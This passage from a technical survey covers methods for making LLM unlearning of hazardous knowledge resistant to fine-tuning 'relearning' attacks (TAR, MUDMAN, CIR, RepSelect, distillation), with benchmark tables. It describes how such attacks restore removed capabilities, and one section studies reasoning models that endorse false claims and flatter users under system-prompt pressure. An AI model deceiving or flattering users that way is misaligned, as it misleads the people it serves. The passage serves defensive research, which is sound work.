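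TAR uses a first-order approximation that treats the attack as adding a fixed displacement d to the weights, so attack(θ) = θ + d and its derivative is the identity matrix I. The outer loop can then compute the gradient of L_TR at the attacked weights and apply it unchanged to the original ones. Suppose a model has one weight, equal to 1, and the attack moves it to 3. If L_TR has a slope of 0.5 at 3, TAR lowers the original weight by η · 0.5. The approximation ignores how changing the starting weights would change d.

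TAR still takes a lot of computation. For hazardous knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues ran 750 outer steps of 64 inner steps each, or 48,000 simulated fine-tuning steps, on eight data-centre GPUs, compared with 150 steps for circuit breakers. To save computation, TAR treats each point along a simulated attack as the end of a separate, shorter attack, and evaluates L_TR at only some of these points. In tests with inner loops of 8 to 64 steps, longer simulations protected the model against longer attacks, so a developer can get more resistance by using more computation.

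They tested each protected model with 24 or 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long, and repeated every attack three times. The table gives WMDP scores, averaged over all attacks for the attacked models. The last column gives accuracy before any attack on MMLU, excluding subjects related to the target.

| Target | Original model | TAR, before attacks | TAR, after attacks | RMU, after attacks | Other knowledge with TAR |
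|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 64.9% | 67.3% → 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 46.0% | 68.2% → 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 42.2% | 68.2% → 60.7% |

TAR resisted these attacks far better than RMU, but it lowered scores on unrelated knowledge by 7.5 to 12.6 points. With a smaller λ_TR, the biology model lost less of this knowledge, scoring 62.5% on other subjects, but its average score after attacks rose to 39.9%.

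A low score after an attack is also weaker evidence of removal than it seems, because attacks that failed to restore hazardous knowledge usually left the model bad at everything else too. Tamirisa and colleagues reply that repairing the model is up to the attacker. But a harmless user whose training data accidentally included some hazardous text could ruin the model in the same way. With clean data, the protected model behaved normally. Fine-tuning on economics raised its economics score from 59.7% to 64.7% and its hazardous biology score only from 28.1% to 30.1%.

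TAR was less effective at preserving refusals. After five attacks, a model trained with TAR to keep refusing complied with an average of 63.9% of harmful requests, compared with 72.5% for the original model. Before any attack, it complied with 31.4%, compared with 14.7% for the original.

### Full-weight and LoRA attacks

TAR simulated only full fine-tuning attacks. In the biology tests, 18 of the 24 full-weight attacks left the model's score between 24% and 30%, close to chance. The two LoRA attacks raised the score to 62% and 68%, almost that of the unprotected model. The gap was smaller for the other subjects, where scores after LoRA attacks were between 32% and 38%.

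TAR was also weak against the remaining six full-weight attacks on the biology model, which reached between 43% and 61% using optimisers or learning-rate settings that the simulation had left out. The likely explanation is that TAR protects the model along the paths it has simulated and some way beyond them, while LoRA moves the weights along a different path.

An earlier version of TAR failed against attacks that mix harmless and hazardous text. When Tamirisa and colleagues added such an attack to the simulation, the average score after two such attacks fell from 58.7% to 29.7%. They expect that developers could close other gaps the same way. However, each addition makes training longer and covers only attacks the developer has thought of.

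### MUDMAN

TAR doesn't rely on an explanation of why simulated attacks help, but *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (Sondej, Yang and colleagues, 2025) suggests one. Ordinary unlearning may only deactivate the part of the network behind a capability. An inactive part doesn't affect the output, so it gets no gradient and training can't erase it. Fine-tuning a copy of the model on the forget set reactivates that part, so it gets a gradient again.

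MUDMAN therefore computes the unlearning gradient on such a copy and applies it to the main model. It trains both in the same loop and periodically makes a fresh copy. Its main addition is disruption masking, a rule for which weights may change.

The rule compares two gradients for each weight. The unlearning gradient belongs to a loss that falls as the model forgets, and the retain gradient to the prediction loss on text that the model should keep. If the two have the same sign, one small change to the weight lowers both losses, and MUDMAN makes it. If the signs differ, forgetting would come at the expense of the retained text, so the unlearning step leaves that weight alone. Here is an example with four weights:

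| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning gradient | 0.04 | −0.02 | 0.02 | −0.01 |
| Retain gradient | 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| Same sign? | yes | no | no | yes |
| Unlearning gradient, normalised | 0.8 | −0.4 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| After masking | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | −0.2 |

With a step size of 0.01, the masked update lowers weight 1 by 0.008 and raises weight 4 by 0.002. For small steps, each weight changes the retain loss by its retain gradient times its change, so the loss falls by 0.0012. Without the mask, weights 2 and 3 would also have changed, and the loss would have risen by 0.0024. The retain gradient from one batch of text is noisy, so MUDMAN uses a running average of it over many batches.

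The fourth row shows the normalisation, in which MUDMAN divides the unlearning gradient by its length (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), here 0.05. Unlearning gradients shrink late in training, and normalisation keeps the steps from shrinking with them. If all four entries were ten times smaller, the normalised row would be the same. In a test on a model with 14 million weights, the prediction loss on the forget set after relearning was 8.51 with normalisation and 4.80 without it.

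Sondej and colleagues tested MUDMAN on models with 14 million, 135 million and about 1 billion weights, which they trained to forget either Python programming or molecular biology. Only the largest, Llama-3.2-1B, scored above chance on WMDP biology, at about 45%. Without unlearning, it scored 43.5% after the same relearning procedure. The score after relearning was lower with MUDMAN than with their version of TAR, mostly because of masking. They allowed a loss of at most one point on MMLU.

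The abstract reports that MUDMAN "outperforms the prior TAR method by 40%" but doesn't define the measure. The comparison used a reduced version of TAR, with a single loop and no initial unlearning stage. Leaving out that stage may matter little, since in Tamirisa and colleagues' own test it changed the biology score after attacks only from 35.2% to 35.5%. The computing budget is a bigger difference. In the WMDP experiment, each method had 480 forward or backward passes for unlearning, a tiny fraction of what the original TAR used. The 40% improvement was therefore measured on small models with a small, equal budget for each method, and it may not hold against TAR at full scale.

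In the MUDMAN experiments, Sondej and colleagues tried simulating the attacker with a LoRA adapter instead of a full copy of the model. The resulting model was less resistant to full-weight relearning than one trained with the full copy, though sometimes only slightly. They also tried LoRA for the relearning test but dropped it because the results were unpredictable, possibly due to some adapters starting from favorable initial values. Developers should therefore test resistance to both full-weight and LoRA fine-tuning, and repeat each LoRA attack from several starting points.

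### Layered unlearning

Deeb and Roger found that training on some of the forgotten facts brings back the others. In *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) take this to mean that unlearning adds a single inhibitor, a mechanism that suppresses all the facts. If so, relearning a few facts disables the inhibitor and brings back the rest. Their method is meant to create several inhibitors, so that disabling one does not disable the others.

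The developer splits the forget set at random into parts called folds. With three folds, A, B and C, training has three stages:

1. Forget A, while retaining B, C and the ordinary retain set.
2. Forget A and B, while retaining C and the ordinary retain set.
3. Forget A, B and C, while retaining the ordinary retain set.

The first stage has to suppress A without affecting B or C, so it should produce an inhibitor specific to A. The second stage may add an inhibitor that covers A and B, and the third may add one that covers all three. An attacker who relearns C then disables only the third inhibitor, and A stays suppressed. Relearning A may disable all three inhibitors. The method should therefore protect mainly against recovering earlier folds by relearning later ones.

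Each stage can use any existing unlearning loss. Qian and colleagues tested RMU and SimNPO on Zephyr-7B, keeping only models that lost at most 10% accuracy on the retain set. They retrained each model on some folds, tested it on WMDP questions from the others, and recorded its best score during retraining. The first score in each table cell is for retraining on multiple-choice questions, and the second is for retraining on ordinary text about the same facts.

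| Method | Retrained on C, tested on A | Retrained on A, tested on C |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 43%, 50% | 45%, 49% |
| Layered RMU | 26%, 36% | 50%, 54% |
| SimNPO | 52%, 55% | 50%, 54% |
| Layered SimNPO | 42%, 47% | 41%, 40% |

As the theory predicts, layered RMU brought accuracy on fold A close to chance for an attacker who had only questions from C, but an attacker who started from A recovered more of C than with ordinary RMU. The developer can't choose which facts an attacker will have, so the average over all six pairs of folds is a fairer measure. Layering lowered that average from 42.5% to 38.5% when the attacker retrained on questions, but only from 47.3% to 46.5% when the attacker retrained on ordinary text.

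Layering helped SimNPO more consistently. With either kind of retraining, the average fell by about 9 points to about 42%, which is still well above chance.

More folds would in principle leave more inhibitors in place, but training has to distinguish each fold from every other, and the number of pairs grows from 3 for three folds to 45 for ten. Qian and colleagues also found the method sensitive to its settings, which the developer has to tune at every stage.

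### Changing only what is specific to the target

Another explanation for easy relearning is that unlearning damages general features rather than the targeted knowledge. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, illustrate this with the sentence "The capital of France is Paris". A model can become less likely to output "Paris" by losing the fact, the meaning of "capital", or the expectation that an answer follows "is". The weight update for forgetting this fact had a cosine similarity of 0.84 with the update for forgetting that Madrid is the capital of Spain, so unlearning one fact would go much of the way towards unlearning the other. An attacker's training data contain the same general features, so fine-tuning quickly repairs them.

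CIR removes the general features before it computes the update. For a single token, the gradient for a weight matrix is the product g·aᵀ, where a is the activation that enters the matrix and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the matrix's output. CIR collects the a and g vectors over the whole forget set and, for each of the two, finds the average and the principal components, which are the directions along which the vectors vary most. Many different facts share these directions, so they are unlikely to be specific to any one fact. CIR subtracts the part of a that lies along the average and the first 24 components, does the same to g with 36 components, and then multiplies the two.

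Suppose an activation is (5, 1), where the first component lies along a direction common to most texts. CIR replaces the activation with (0, 1), so the update no longer changes the matrix's output for inputs along that direction.

Sondej and Yang stop training as soon as the prediction loss on Wikipedia text has risen by 0.1%. They chose this limit after comparing 50 unlearning runs, in which relearning reversed only forgetting that happened after the loss had passed the limit.

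They tested CIR on Llama-3.1-8B by training the unlearned model for 100 passes over 80% of the facts, then testing it on the other 20%. After this relearning, the drop in accuracy from CIR was 80 times as large as the drop from circuit breakers in biology and 30 times as large in cybersecurity, although they let circuit breakers raise the Wikipedia loss by 3%. These ratios are a poor guide to the final accuracy because circuit breakers had hardly any lasting effect. A lasting drop of 24 points is 80 times a drop of 0.3 points. In a variant without retain training, which performed worse than the full method, accuracy after relearning was 51% in biology and 41% in cybersecurity.

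*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* offers a mathematical reason why minor components, the directions in which activations vary little, should resist relearning. In a simplified model of training, the share of a change that relearning reverses along one direction is about

1 − e^(−cσ²T)

where σ² is the variance of the activations along that direction, T is the number of relearning steps and c is a constant. If relearning has reversed 90% of the change along a main direction, it has reversed only about 2% along a direction with a hundredth of the variance. But with ten times as many steps the second figure rises to about 21%, and with a hundred times as many to 90%. The formula therefore predicts slower relearning, not permanent loss. The paper argues separately that an attacker can't reliably rebuild minor components even in a long attack, because the gradients along them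 average out over a batch.

The resulting method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), removes the average and the main components from the activations when computing the loss. With RMU, for example, it pulls only the remaining part of each activation towards the random target. CIR filters the weight update instead, so a developer can combine the two methods.

The experiments also independently tested CIR on Llama-3.1-8B. They included MLP breaking, the loss that Sondej and Yang had designed for CIR, which turns the MLP blocks' outputs on hazardous text away from their original direction. The original model scored 57.6% on these WMDP cybersecurity questions and 65.1% on MMLU. As in the CIR experiments, the facts used for relearning were different from those tested.

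| Method | After unlearning | After relearning | MMLU after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% | 52.8% |
| RMU with MCU | 28.8% | 53.9% | 49.3% |
| RMU with CIR | 28.0% | 50.5% | 64.1% |
| RMU with both | 31.7% | 43.3% | 64.7% |
| MLP breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% | 61.8% |
| MLP breaking with MCU | 26.0% | 52.0% | 60.4% |
| MLP breaking with CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 65.0% |
| MLP breaking with both | 25.9% | 31.6% | 64.7% |

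These results confirm that CIR makes relearning harder and preserves general knowledge, though its effect depends heavily on the loss function. With MLP breaking, adding CIR increased the lasting drop from 2 points to about 20. With RMU, it increased the lasting drop only from 3 points to 7. In biology, CIR lowered RMU's score after relearning from 49.8% to 47.6%.

MCU made little difference without CIR. A loss that acts only on minor components doesn't strictly confine the weight update to them, because the gradient still passes back through the weights that produced the activations. This may be why filtering the update itself worked better. The best combination ended about 7 points above chance.

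### RepSelect

In *RepSelect*, Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) simplify CIR and extend it from facts to tendencies, such as giving abusive or flattering replies. They measured where different kinds of training change the weights of Llama-3.1-8B. For a fine-tuning attack, 34% of the change within the directions they analysed was in the 50 directions along which activations on the forget set vary most. The share was between 33% and 41% for standard unlearning methods and about 6% for RepSelect.

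RepSelect first trains a LoRA adapter on the forget set for one pass, to bring out behaviour that the model normally suppresses. With the adapter on, it sums the unlearning gradient for each weight matrix over the whole forget set. It then weakens the 512 strongest directions in this gradient, each in proportion to its strength, so that a direction ten times as strong as the weakest of the 512 keeps a tenth of its size. CIR, by contrast, removes its chosen directions completely. RepSelect applies the filtered gradient to the model in a single update and discards the adapter.

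Leaving out the adapter made little difference for hazardous knowledge, but it reduced the benefit by between 14% and 66% for tendencies and for facts about real people.

Sondej and colleagues tested RepSelect on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, with five forget sets each. After 10 passes of relearning on separate examples, they measured the average probability per token that the model gave to the target answers. In all 15 combinations, the lasting drop in this probability was 4 to 40 times as large with RepSelect as with the best of five baselines. The baselines were gradient difference, NPO, SimNPO, RMU and a distillation method called UNDIAL. None of them is designed specifically to resist relearning, so the comparison doesn't show whether RepSelect improves on TAR, MUDMAN or CIR.

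| Model and target | After unlearning | After relearning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, hazardous biology | 0.017 | 0.033 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, hazardous biology | 0.023 | 0.034 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, replies about animal abuse | 0.128 | 0.178 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, replies about animal abuse | 0.090 | 0.183 |

The biology answers stayed improbable, while much of the suppression of abusive replies disappeared. Sondej and colleagues point out that small reductions in token probability compound over a long answer. If each token is 13% less likely, a particular 50-token answer is about a thousand times less likely. This compounding matters less for a tendency such as abusiveness than for a fact, because a model can be abusive in many different words.

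RepSelect was also tested against an attacker who knows how it works and filters the relearning updates in the same way. This attacker recovered less of the capability than one who fine-tuned normally. For Llama's biology answers, the probability rose to 0.023, compared with 0.033 under normal fine-tuning. The test is sensible but covers only one way of exploiting the method.

### Comparing the tests

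The relearning budgets differ too much for the scores to rank the methods. A typical attack on TAR used 500 steps of 64 passages each, or 32,000 passages. RepSelect's biology test trained on 282 short texts 10 times each, or 2,820 in all. CIR's test trained on fewer than a hundred facts 100 times each. The MUDMAN tests used much smaller models and 120 to 300 passes through the network, which is only about 60 to 150 updates because each update needs a forward and a backward pass.

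For comparison, one of Tamirisa and colleagues' attacks overcame the older method LLMU in fewer than 20 steps. All these attacks use far less compute than pretraining, and Tamirisa and colleagues assume an attacker who can't use a significant fraction of that compute. The results therefore measure tamper resistance only up to a limit and don't establish that the capability was removed.

The methods also differ in what they were trained to forget. TAR's forget sets were large collections of text about a whole subject. CIR's forget set consisted of three sentences about each benchmark question, written by a language model. RepSelect also used paraphrases of the benchmark's facts, whereas Li and colleagues had kept the WMDP questions out of training. Sondej and Yang acknowledge that real protection would require orders of magnitude more facts, which experts would have to collect and keep secret.

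TAR has had the most outside testing, by Qi and colleagues and by Che and colleagues. After Qi and colleagues' tests, Tamirisa and colleagues found that hazardous text accidentally included in their retain set had made the early version vulnerable to a change of question format. They also found that a bug in a software library had made their test attacks reuse data orders from training. After they fixed both problems, the model reliably resisted most attacks for 500 steps, but by 1,000 steps the result depended on the order of the data.

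Outside researchers tested CIR on Llama-3.1-8B, as described above. The figures given here for MUDMAN, layered unlearning, MCU and RepSelect come from the teams that proposed them. MUDMAN, CIR and RepSelect share a lead developer, Filip Sondej.

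## What else is lost, and which targets can be separated

TAR made relearning harder, but it also clearly reduced performance in unrelated subjects. Gentler methods do less damage overall, but they can still destroy much of what a model knows about subjects close to the target, and the usual tests often miss this.

### How the damage spreads

Unlearning harms other abilities because a model uses the same weights for many texts. One training step on a forget text changes a weight matrix by −η · g · aᵀ, where η is the step size, g is the gradient at the output and a is the incoming activation. For another text, with activation b, the same step changes the matrix's output by −η · g · (a·b). This change is large when the two activations overlap, because the dot product a·b sums the products of their matching entries.

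Suppose the forget text's activation a is (3, 1). Its dot product with itself is 3 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 10. If a harmless virology question has the activation (3, −1), its dot product with a is 8, so the matrix's output for that question changes 80% as much. A text with the activation (−1, 3) has a dot product of 0 with a, so the step doesn't change the matrix's output for it.

In real models, activations overlap heavily even between texts that share little more than their form. Sondej and Yang suspect that unlearning hazardous biology therefore damages many harmless biological concepts. They also tested how well blocking changes to selected weights prevents such damage. They made a model unlearn the fact that Paris is the capital of France, and used a similar fact about Rome to choose which weights to block. When they blocked single weights, the damage to a fact about Madrid was still 33% as large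 as the forgetting of a paraphrase of the Paris fact. Blocking whole rows and columns of the weight matrix reduced this to 5%.

The retain loss repairs some of the damage, but mainly on text that resembles the retain set. According to *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024), the biology retain set released with WMDP consists of general biology papers, filtered by keyword to exclude topics close to the test questions. This filter keeps out hazardous material, but also the harmless topics that overlap most with the target.

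### Why an average can hide a large loss

MMLU covers 57 subjects, so a large loss in one subject has little effect on the average. If a model scores 60% in every subject and unlearning lowers only its virology score, to 40%, the average across subjects falls by just 0.35 points, to 59.65%.

Other papers, including *ICCU* (2026), pool all of MMLU's roughly 14,000 questions, so a subject counts in proportion to its number of questions. If virology had 150 questions, a 20-point fall would mean 30 more wrong answers, and the pooled score would fall by about 0.2 points. Different teams have reported MMLU scores from 57.7% to 58.8% for the unmodified Zephyr-7B, so a 0.2-point fall would be easy to dismiss as noise.

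The first version of RMU had this effect on Zephyr-7B, as Li and colleagues found when they trained it to lose hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge:

| MMLU subject | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Virology | 52.4% | 22.9% |
| Computer security | 63.0% | 50.0% |
| College computer science | 50.0% | 47.0% |
| College biology | 65.3% | 64.6% |
| All subjects | 58.5% | 57.0% |

Virology fell to slightly below the level of guessing. If each subject counts equally, virology and computer security together account for half of the 1.5-point fall in the average. Computer science outside security lost only 3 points, but these questions test knowledge of computing rather than the ability to write a working program, so they could miss damage to ordinary programming. SCRUB, by contrast, left virology at 41.0% but lowered college biology to 53.5% and the overall score to 51.9%.

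### Measuring losses around the target

In *RippleBench*, Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025) measured how the damage changes with distance from the target. They took 584 topics from the WMDP biology questions, retrieved up to 1,000 related Wikipedia articles for each, and had a language model write 352,961 multiple-choice questions about them. They computed the average fall in accuracy at each distance from the original topic. The distances are imperfect because they depend on similarity between texts. For the herbicide Agent Orange, the nearest articles include ones about an album of the same name and the colour orange.

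They applied the test to the eight methods in Che and colleagues' benchmark, on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Every method did the most damage near the target and less further away. With ELM, accuracy recovered smoothly with distance, but with gradient difference and TAR it stayed well below the original even on distant topics. ELM and RMU each produced nearly the same pattern on the other models tested, so the side effects seem to depend more on the method than on the model.

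The unlearned models also did much worse on the WMDP questions than on new questions about the same topics. Rinberg and colleagues conclude that the methods suppress particular wordings more than the underlying concepts. Another possible explanation is that training protected the answers to the new questions, because those questions come from Wikipedia and the retain set in the original RMU experiments was also Wikipedia text.

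Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, searched for failures by generating questions close to the forgotten material and in other areas where an unlearned model might fail. In the worst case, unlearned models gave irrelevant or nonsensical replies to 98.7% of the test questions, although the original model could answer them. Ordinary users would presumably encounter far fewer of these failures, because the test questions were designed to find weak points. *Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) extends the approach to models that also read images, where a particular combination of a harmless picture and a harmless question can cause a failure.

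### When a change is not damage

Damage is harder to define once someone trains an unlearned model on a new task, because that training should change the model. In *Not All Change Is Damage*, published in October 2026, Li, Tao and colleagues call a model's ability to learn new tasks its plasticity. They point out that a model may resist relearning only because it has become bad at learning anything. TAR's retain loss can't detect this, since it measures the model's abilities only before the simulated attack.

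Their method, update-matched unlearning, simulates relearning as TAR does but compares the result with a different reference. Let θ₀ be the weights after ordinary unlearning, θ the weights of the defended model, which start out equal to θ₀, and Δ the change that a simulated relearning run makes to the weights. Training minimises

L_forget(θ + Δ) + λ · D(θ₀ + Δ, θ + Δ)

where D measures how much the predictions of two models differ on the retain set. An obvious alternative would be to compare θ + Δ with θ₀, the model as it was before the update. But the update also changes predictions on the retain set, and that comparison would penalise all of those changes. If both models receive the same update, the changes they share cancel out, and only the difference due to the defence remains.

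For example, suppose the update raises the undefended model's probability of a correct answer on the retain set from 0.5 to 0.7. If the defended model also reaches 0.7, comparing it with the old value of 0.5 counts the improvement as damage. If the defence keeps the model at 0.5, the same comparison misses its failure to learn. The update-matched comparison uses 0.7 as the reference, so it shows no difference in the first case and a shortfall of 0.2 in the second.

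Li, Tao and colleagues train the defence as a LoRA adapter and merge it into the model. They also test how well several saved versions learn a news classification task, and use the results to choose which one to release. The table compares the two references on a 3-billion-weight Llama model trained with gradient difference to forget 1% of the TOFU authors. The middle column shows how closely the model's answers match the forgotten ones after an attacker retrains it on a tenth of the forget set.

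| Model | Match with forgotten answers after relearning | News classification accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference alone | 45.4 | 82.0% |
| With defence, compared with the old model | 23.9 | 78.9% |
| With defence, update-matched | 25.0 | 85.2% |

Both defences reduced relearning by a similar amount, but only the update-matched one improved the model's ability to learn the new task. The model reached 86.7% accuracy on that task before any unlearning. Lowering λ with the old reference raised accuracy to 81.4%, but relearning then restored nearly as much as it did without a defence.

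In tests with three unlearning methods, two benchmarks and two models, update-matched unlearning lowered the match with forgotten answers after this attack by an average of 28.8 points and raised accuracy on new tasks by 3.5 points. Protection was limited in some cases, such as RMU on the same Llama model, where relearning brought the match back to 52.3. The main experiments tested unlearning of facts about people in models with 3 or 4 billion weights, so they provide little evidence on whether the method can protect against relearning a broad hazardous skill.

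### Harmless parts and rare details

Even if unlearning had no side effects, a developer would have to decide what to remove. Barez and colleagues warn that a model can rebuild a dual-use capability from harmless knowledge, which would make this choice difficult. A model that has lost one route for making a dangerous chemical might use ordinary chemistry and general reasoning to work out another that starts from different materials. In that case, removing every hazardous fact on a list would not remove the capability.

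They rank targets by how hard they are to trace to particular training data. Single documents are the easiest, followed by general knowledge spread over many documents, knowledge that is dangerous only in some contexts, and capabilities that arise from several basic skills. Removing too much can make a model less safe. For instance, a model that no longer understands security vulnerabilities may fail to avoid them when it writes code.

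The argument depends on whether the model can work out the missing information, and Barez and colleagues support it with examples rather than measurements. According to *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, some information is very hard to rediscover from scratch. Many findings in virology, for example, come from experiments, so a model can't derive them from general principles alone. Other information, such as known types of software vulnerability, is easier to work out. The post argues that removing this easier information could still help if the model has to write out its reasoning, because a monitor could then notice the model trying to rediscover it.

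Removing one rare detail can matter when a task needs several. Suppose a task requires five details, a single mistake ruins it, and a model gets each detail right 90% of the time. The model gets all five right 59% of the time. If unlearning forces it to guess one of the five from four options, its success rate falls to 16%.

This calculation assumes that the attacker can't look up the missing detail or find a method that doesn't need it. According to the post, removal doesn't help when the prompt supplies the information, and models will probably get better at rediscovering it. Removal also can't stop someone from misusing knowledge that the developer wants the model to keep. For example, a student in a hacking competition needs much the same skills as a criminal.

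The argument that harmful capabilities can be assembled from harmless parts is therefore strongest in cybersecurity, where many of the parts are ordinary programming knowledge. It is weaker in biology, where success can depend on experimental details that are hard to guess, although a model with web access could still find any that are public.

### Facts, skills and behaviours

Isolated facts are the easiest target, because a developer can list them and check the result with Deeb and Roger's test on held-out facts. Skills are harder to separate from what the model should keep. *The case for unlearning* suggests that a developer could remove a skill by removing the information it depends on, such as Python syntax. But a model without that information couldn't help with legitimate Python programs either.

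When the target is an unwanted behaviour, such as writing abuse, the model can keep its knowledge but should stop using it for that behaviour. Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, found that RMU, a loss designed to remove dangerous knowledge, worked poorly on toxic language. Their version reduced toxicity by only 2–3%.

They trained simple classifiers to recognise toxic text from the activations at different layers of Llama-3.1-8B. The classifiers' weights gave a direction for toxicity at each layer, and these directions mostly had a cosine similarity below 0.5 with one another. A loss that targets a single direction would therefore miss much of the signal. Their second loss instead penalises

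(h₁ · w₁)² + (h₂ · w₂)² + …

where hᵢ is the activation at layer i for the last token of a toxic text and wᵢ is the toxicity direction at that layer. The loss is zero when every activation is at right angles to its direction. Applied to nine layers spread through the model, it reduced toxicity by 6–24%.

Atil and colleagues judged the trade-off by multiplying a score for forgetting by a score for general knowledge. The best possible result is 1.

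| Model | Dangerous knowledge: original, RMU, new loss | Toxicity: original, RMU, new loss |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.29, 0.29, 0.00 | 0.34, 0.33, 0.43 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.28, 0.40, 0.43 | 0.32, 0.31, 0.34 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.30, 0.30, 0.33 | 0.43, 0.43, 0.45 |
| Olmo3-7B | 0.27, 0.28, 0.35 | 0.32, 0.30, 0.35 |

These results support using different losses for the two targets, but the improvements on the toxicity target were small on three of the four models, and the new loss for dangerous knowledge failed completely on Llama.

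### Unlearning deceptive behaviour

Some behaviours are unwanted only in certain contexts. In *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (September 2026), Tang and Khanna tried to stop two 32-billion-weight reasoning models, QwQ and a version of DeepSeek-R1, from making statements that contradict what they say when not under pressure.

In most of the examples, a system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) gave the model the goal of agreeing with the user, who then stated something false. Tang and Khanna also asked the model the same question without this pressure, and kept only the cases where it answered correctly then but endorsed the false claim under pressure. The forget set therefore contained the model's own deception about facts it knew. They trained rank-16 adapters for 500 steps and tested them on other questions.

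The experiments compared NPO, which makes the deceptive answer less likely, with two methods that train the model towards an honest answer. Counterfactual distillation trains the model to reproduce, when under pressure, the reasoning and answer it gave without pressure. PACT adds a short passage to that reasoning in which the model notes the pressure and decides not to follow it. PACT also includes a retain set of legitimate system prompts, such as instructions about format or requests to keep a secret.

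| Method | Deceptive answers (R1, QwQ) | Secrets kept out of 30 (R1, QwQ) | System instructions followed (R1, QwQ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 50.4%, 66.6% | 28, 27 | 82.4%, 94.2% |
| NPO | 25.0%, 2.5% | 25, 18 | 82.6%, 96.6% |
| Counterfactual distillation | 2.5%, 0.7% | 2, 2 | 54.8%, 74.8% |
| PACT | 2.5%, 1.0% | 25, 28 | 81.4%, 93.6% |

NPO left much of the deception in one model. In the other, it mostly removed the false claim but kept the flattery, as in "your intuition is *so close* to the truth!" Counterfactual distillation nearly eliminated deception in both, but it also taught the models to ignore their context, which Tang and Khanna call context blindness. For example, QwQ's compliance with an instruction never to use commas fell from 100% to 20% after training. Scores on MMLU and a test of school mathematics barely changed, because their questions come without a system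 prompt.

PACT avoided most of this damage, but the deceptive behaviour returned quickly under further training. Tang and Khanna trained the models for ten steps on deceptive answers to ten questions that they had not used for unlearning. An automatic text match then classed 71.8% of QwQ's test answers and 77.7% of R1's as deceptive, up from 2.9% and 6.8% before this training. The original models' rates were 71.1% and 63.1%.

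The same ten examples made the original QwQ and R1 deceptive on only 44% and 31% of the questions they had previously answered honestly. The behaviour's rapid return therefore suggests that much of it was still latent in the weights. Tests of the activations support this, showing that the models still detected the pressure after unlearning, but a change in the late layers counteracted its effect on the answer.

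Adding a simulated attack to counterfactual distillation, as in TAR, kept deception at 3.7% and 9.7% after the same ten steps, but the protection failed on QwQ after 25 examples. The simulated attack also made context blindness worse. When the user applied pressure, the reasoning mentioned the user in only 7% of cases for QwQ and 4% for R1, compared with 34% and 14% without it.

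## Keeping the capability out from the start, and what developers have done

The methods described so far adjust weights that already hold the target knowledge. TAR and its successors slow relearning this way, but the knowledge may still be there. A developer can instead make sure that the released weights never learn the target, by copying an unlearned model's behaviour into new weights, filtering the training data, or confining the target to a part of the network and deleting that part before release.

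### Copying an unlearned model into new weights

Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the predictions of another, the teacher. Companies use it to make small, cheap models that behave much like large ones. The student's loss is usually the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

Σ_i p_i · log(p_i / q_i)

where p_i is the probability that the teacher gives to token i and q_i is the probability that the student gives to it. The loss is zero when the two agree on every token.

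Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, used distillation to test whether making a model behave as if it had never learned a capability is enough to remove it. They trained a model with 100 million weights on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a second model on the English alone. The second model is the ideal result of unlearning Korean. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's predictions in both languages, until the loss was close to zero and the two models responded to Korean in almost the same way.

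With further training on Korean, the bilingual model relearned the language much faster than the English-only model learned it. A student that started from random weights and copied the same predictions learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. The results were similar in arithmetic, where the aim was to keep addition and subtraction and remove multiplication and division.

This happens because the loss depends only on the outputs, so once the outputs match, the gradient vanishes and the weights stop changing. The bilingual model can reach that point by redirecting its final predictions while keeping most of the weights that process Korean. A student with random weights has no Korean-processing structure to begin with, and doesn't build it by copying a teacher that can't predict Korean. So even if an output-level method reproduced the ideal model's answers exactly, the resulting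 model could still relearn quickly.

In practice the ideal teacher doesn't exist, since a developer who had it would release it. Lee and colleagues therefore used unlearned models as teachers. They made each teacher with gradient difference, RMU or MaxEnt (which trains the model to spread its probability evenly over all possible next tokens on the forget set), then distilled it into a randomly initialized student. The students resisted relearning much better than their teachers did, and in some cases about as well as a model trained on filtered data.

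The result depends on how well unlearning worked on the teacher. In arithmetic, the RMU teacher solved 62% of the addition and subtraction problems and 6.8% of the multiplication and division problems. The MaxEnt teacher solved 80% and 1.3%. The RMU teacher's student was more resistant than its teacher, but it compared less well with the model trained on filtered data.

A teacher can also pass on knowledge that no training text contains, because the student is trained to match the teacher's probabilities for all tokens, not just the most likely one. For example, if a harmless sentence ends with the name of an ordinary laboratory technique, and the teacher gives that name a probability of 0.7 and the name of a dangerous technique 0.2, the student learns both. Filtering the distillation text is therefore not a safe substitute for having the teacher unlearn the knowledge first. Unlearning can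 also fall short. In a small experiment by the same team, a teacher had unlearned how to tell stories involving trees, but its student still relearned the skill easily.

### Trading computation for resistance

Training a student from random weights takes a lot of computation. Lee and colleagues developed a cheaper version, Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs (UNDO), which damages the unlearned model and then repairs it. The student starts from

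θ_student = (1 − α) · θ_unlearned + α · β · N

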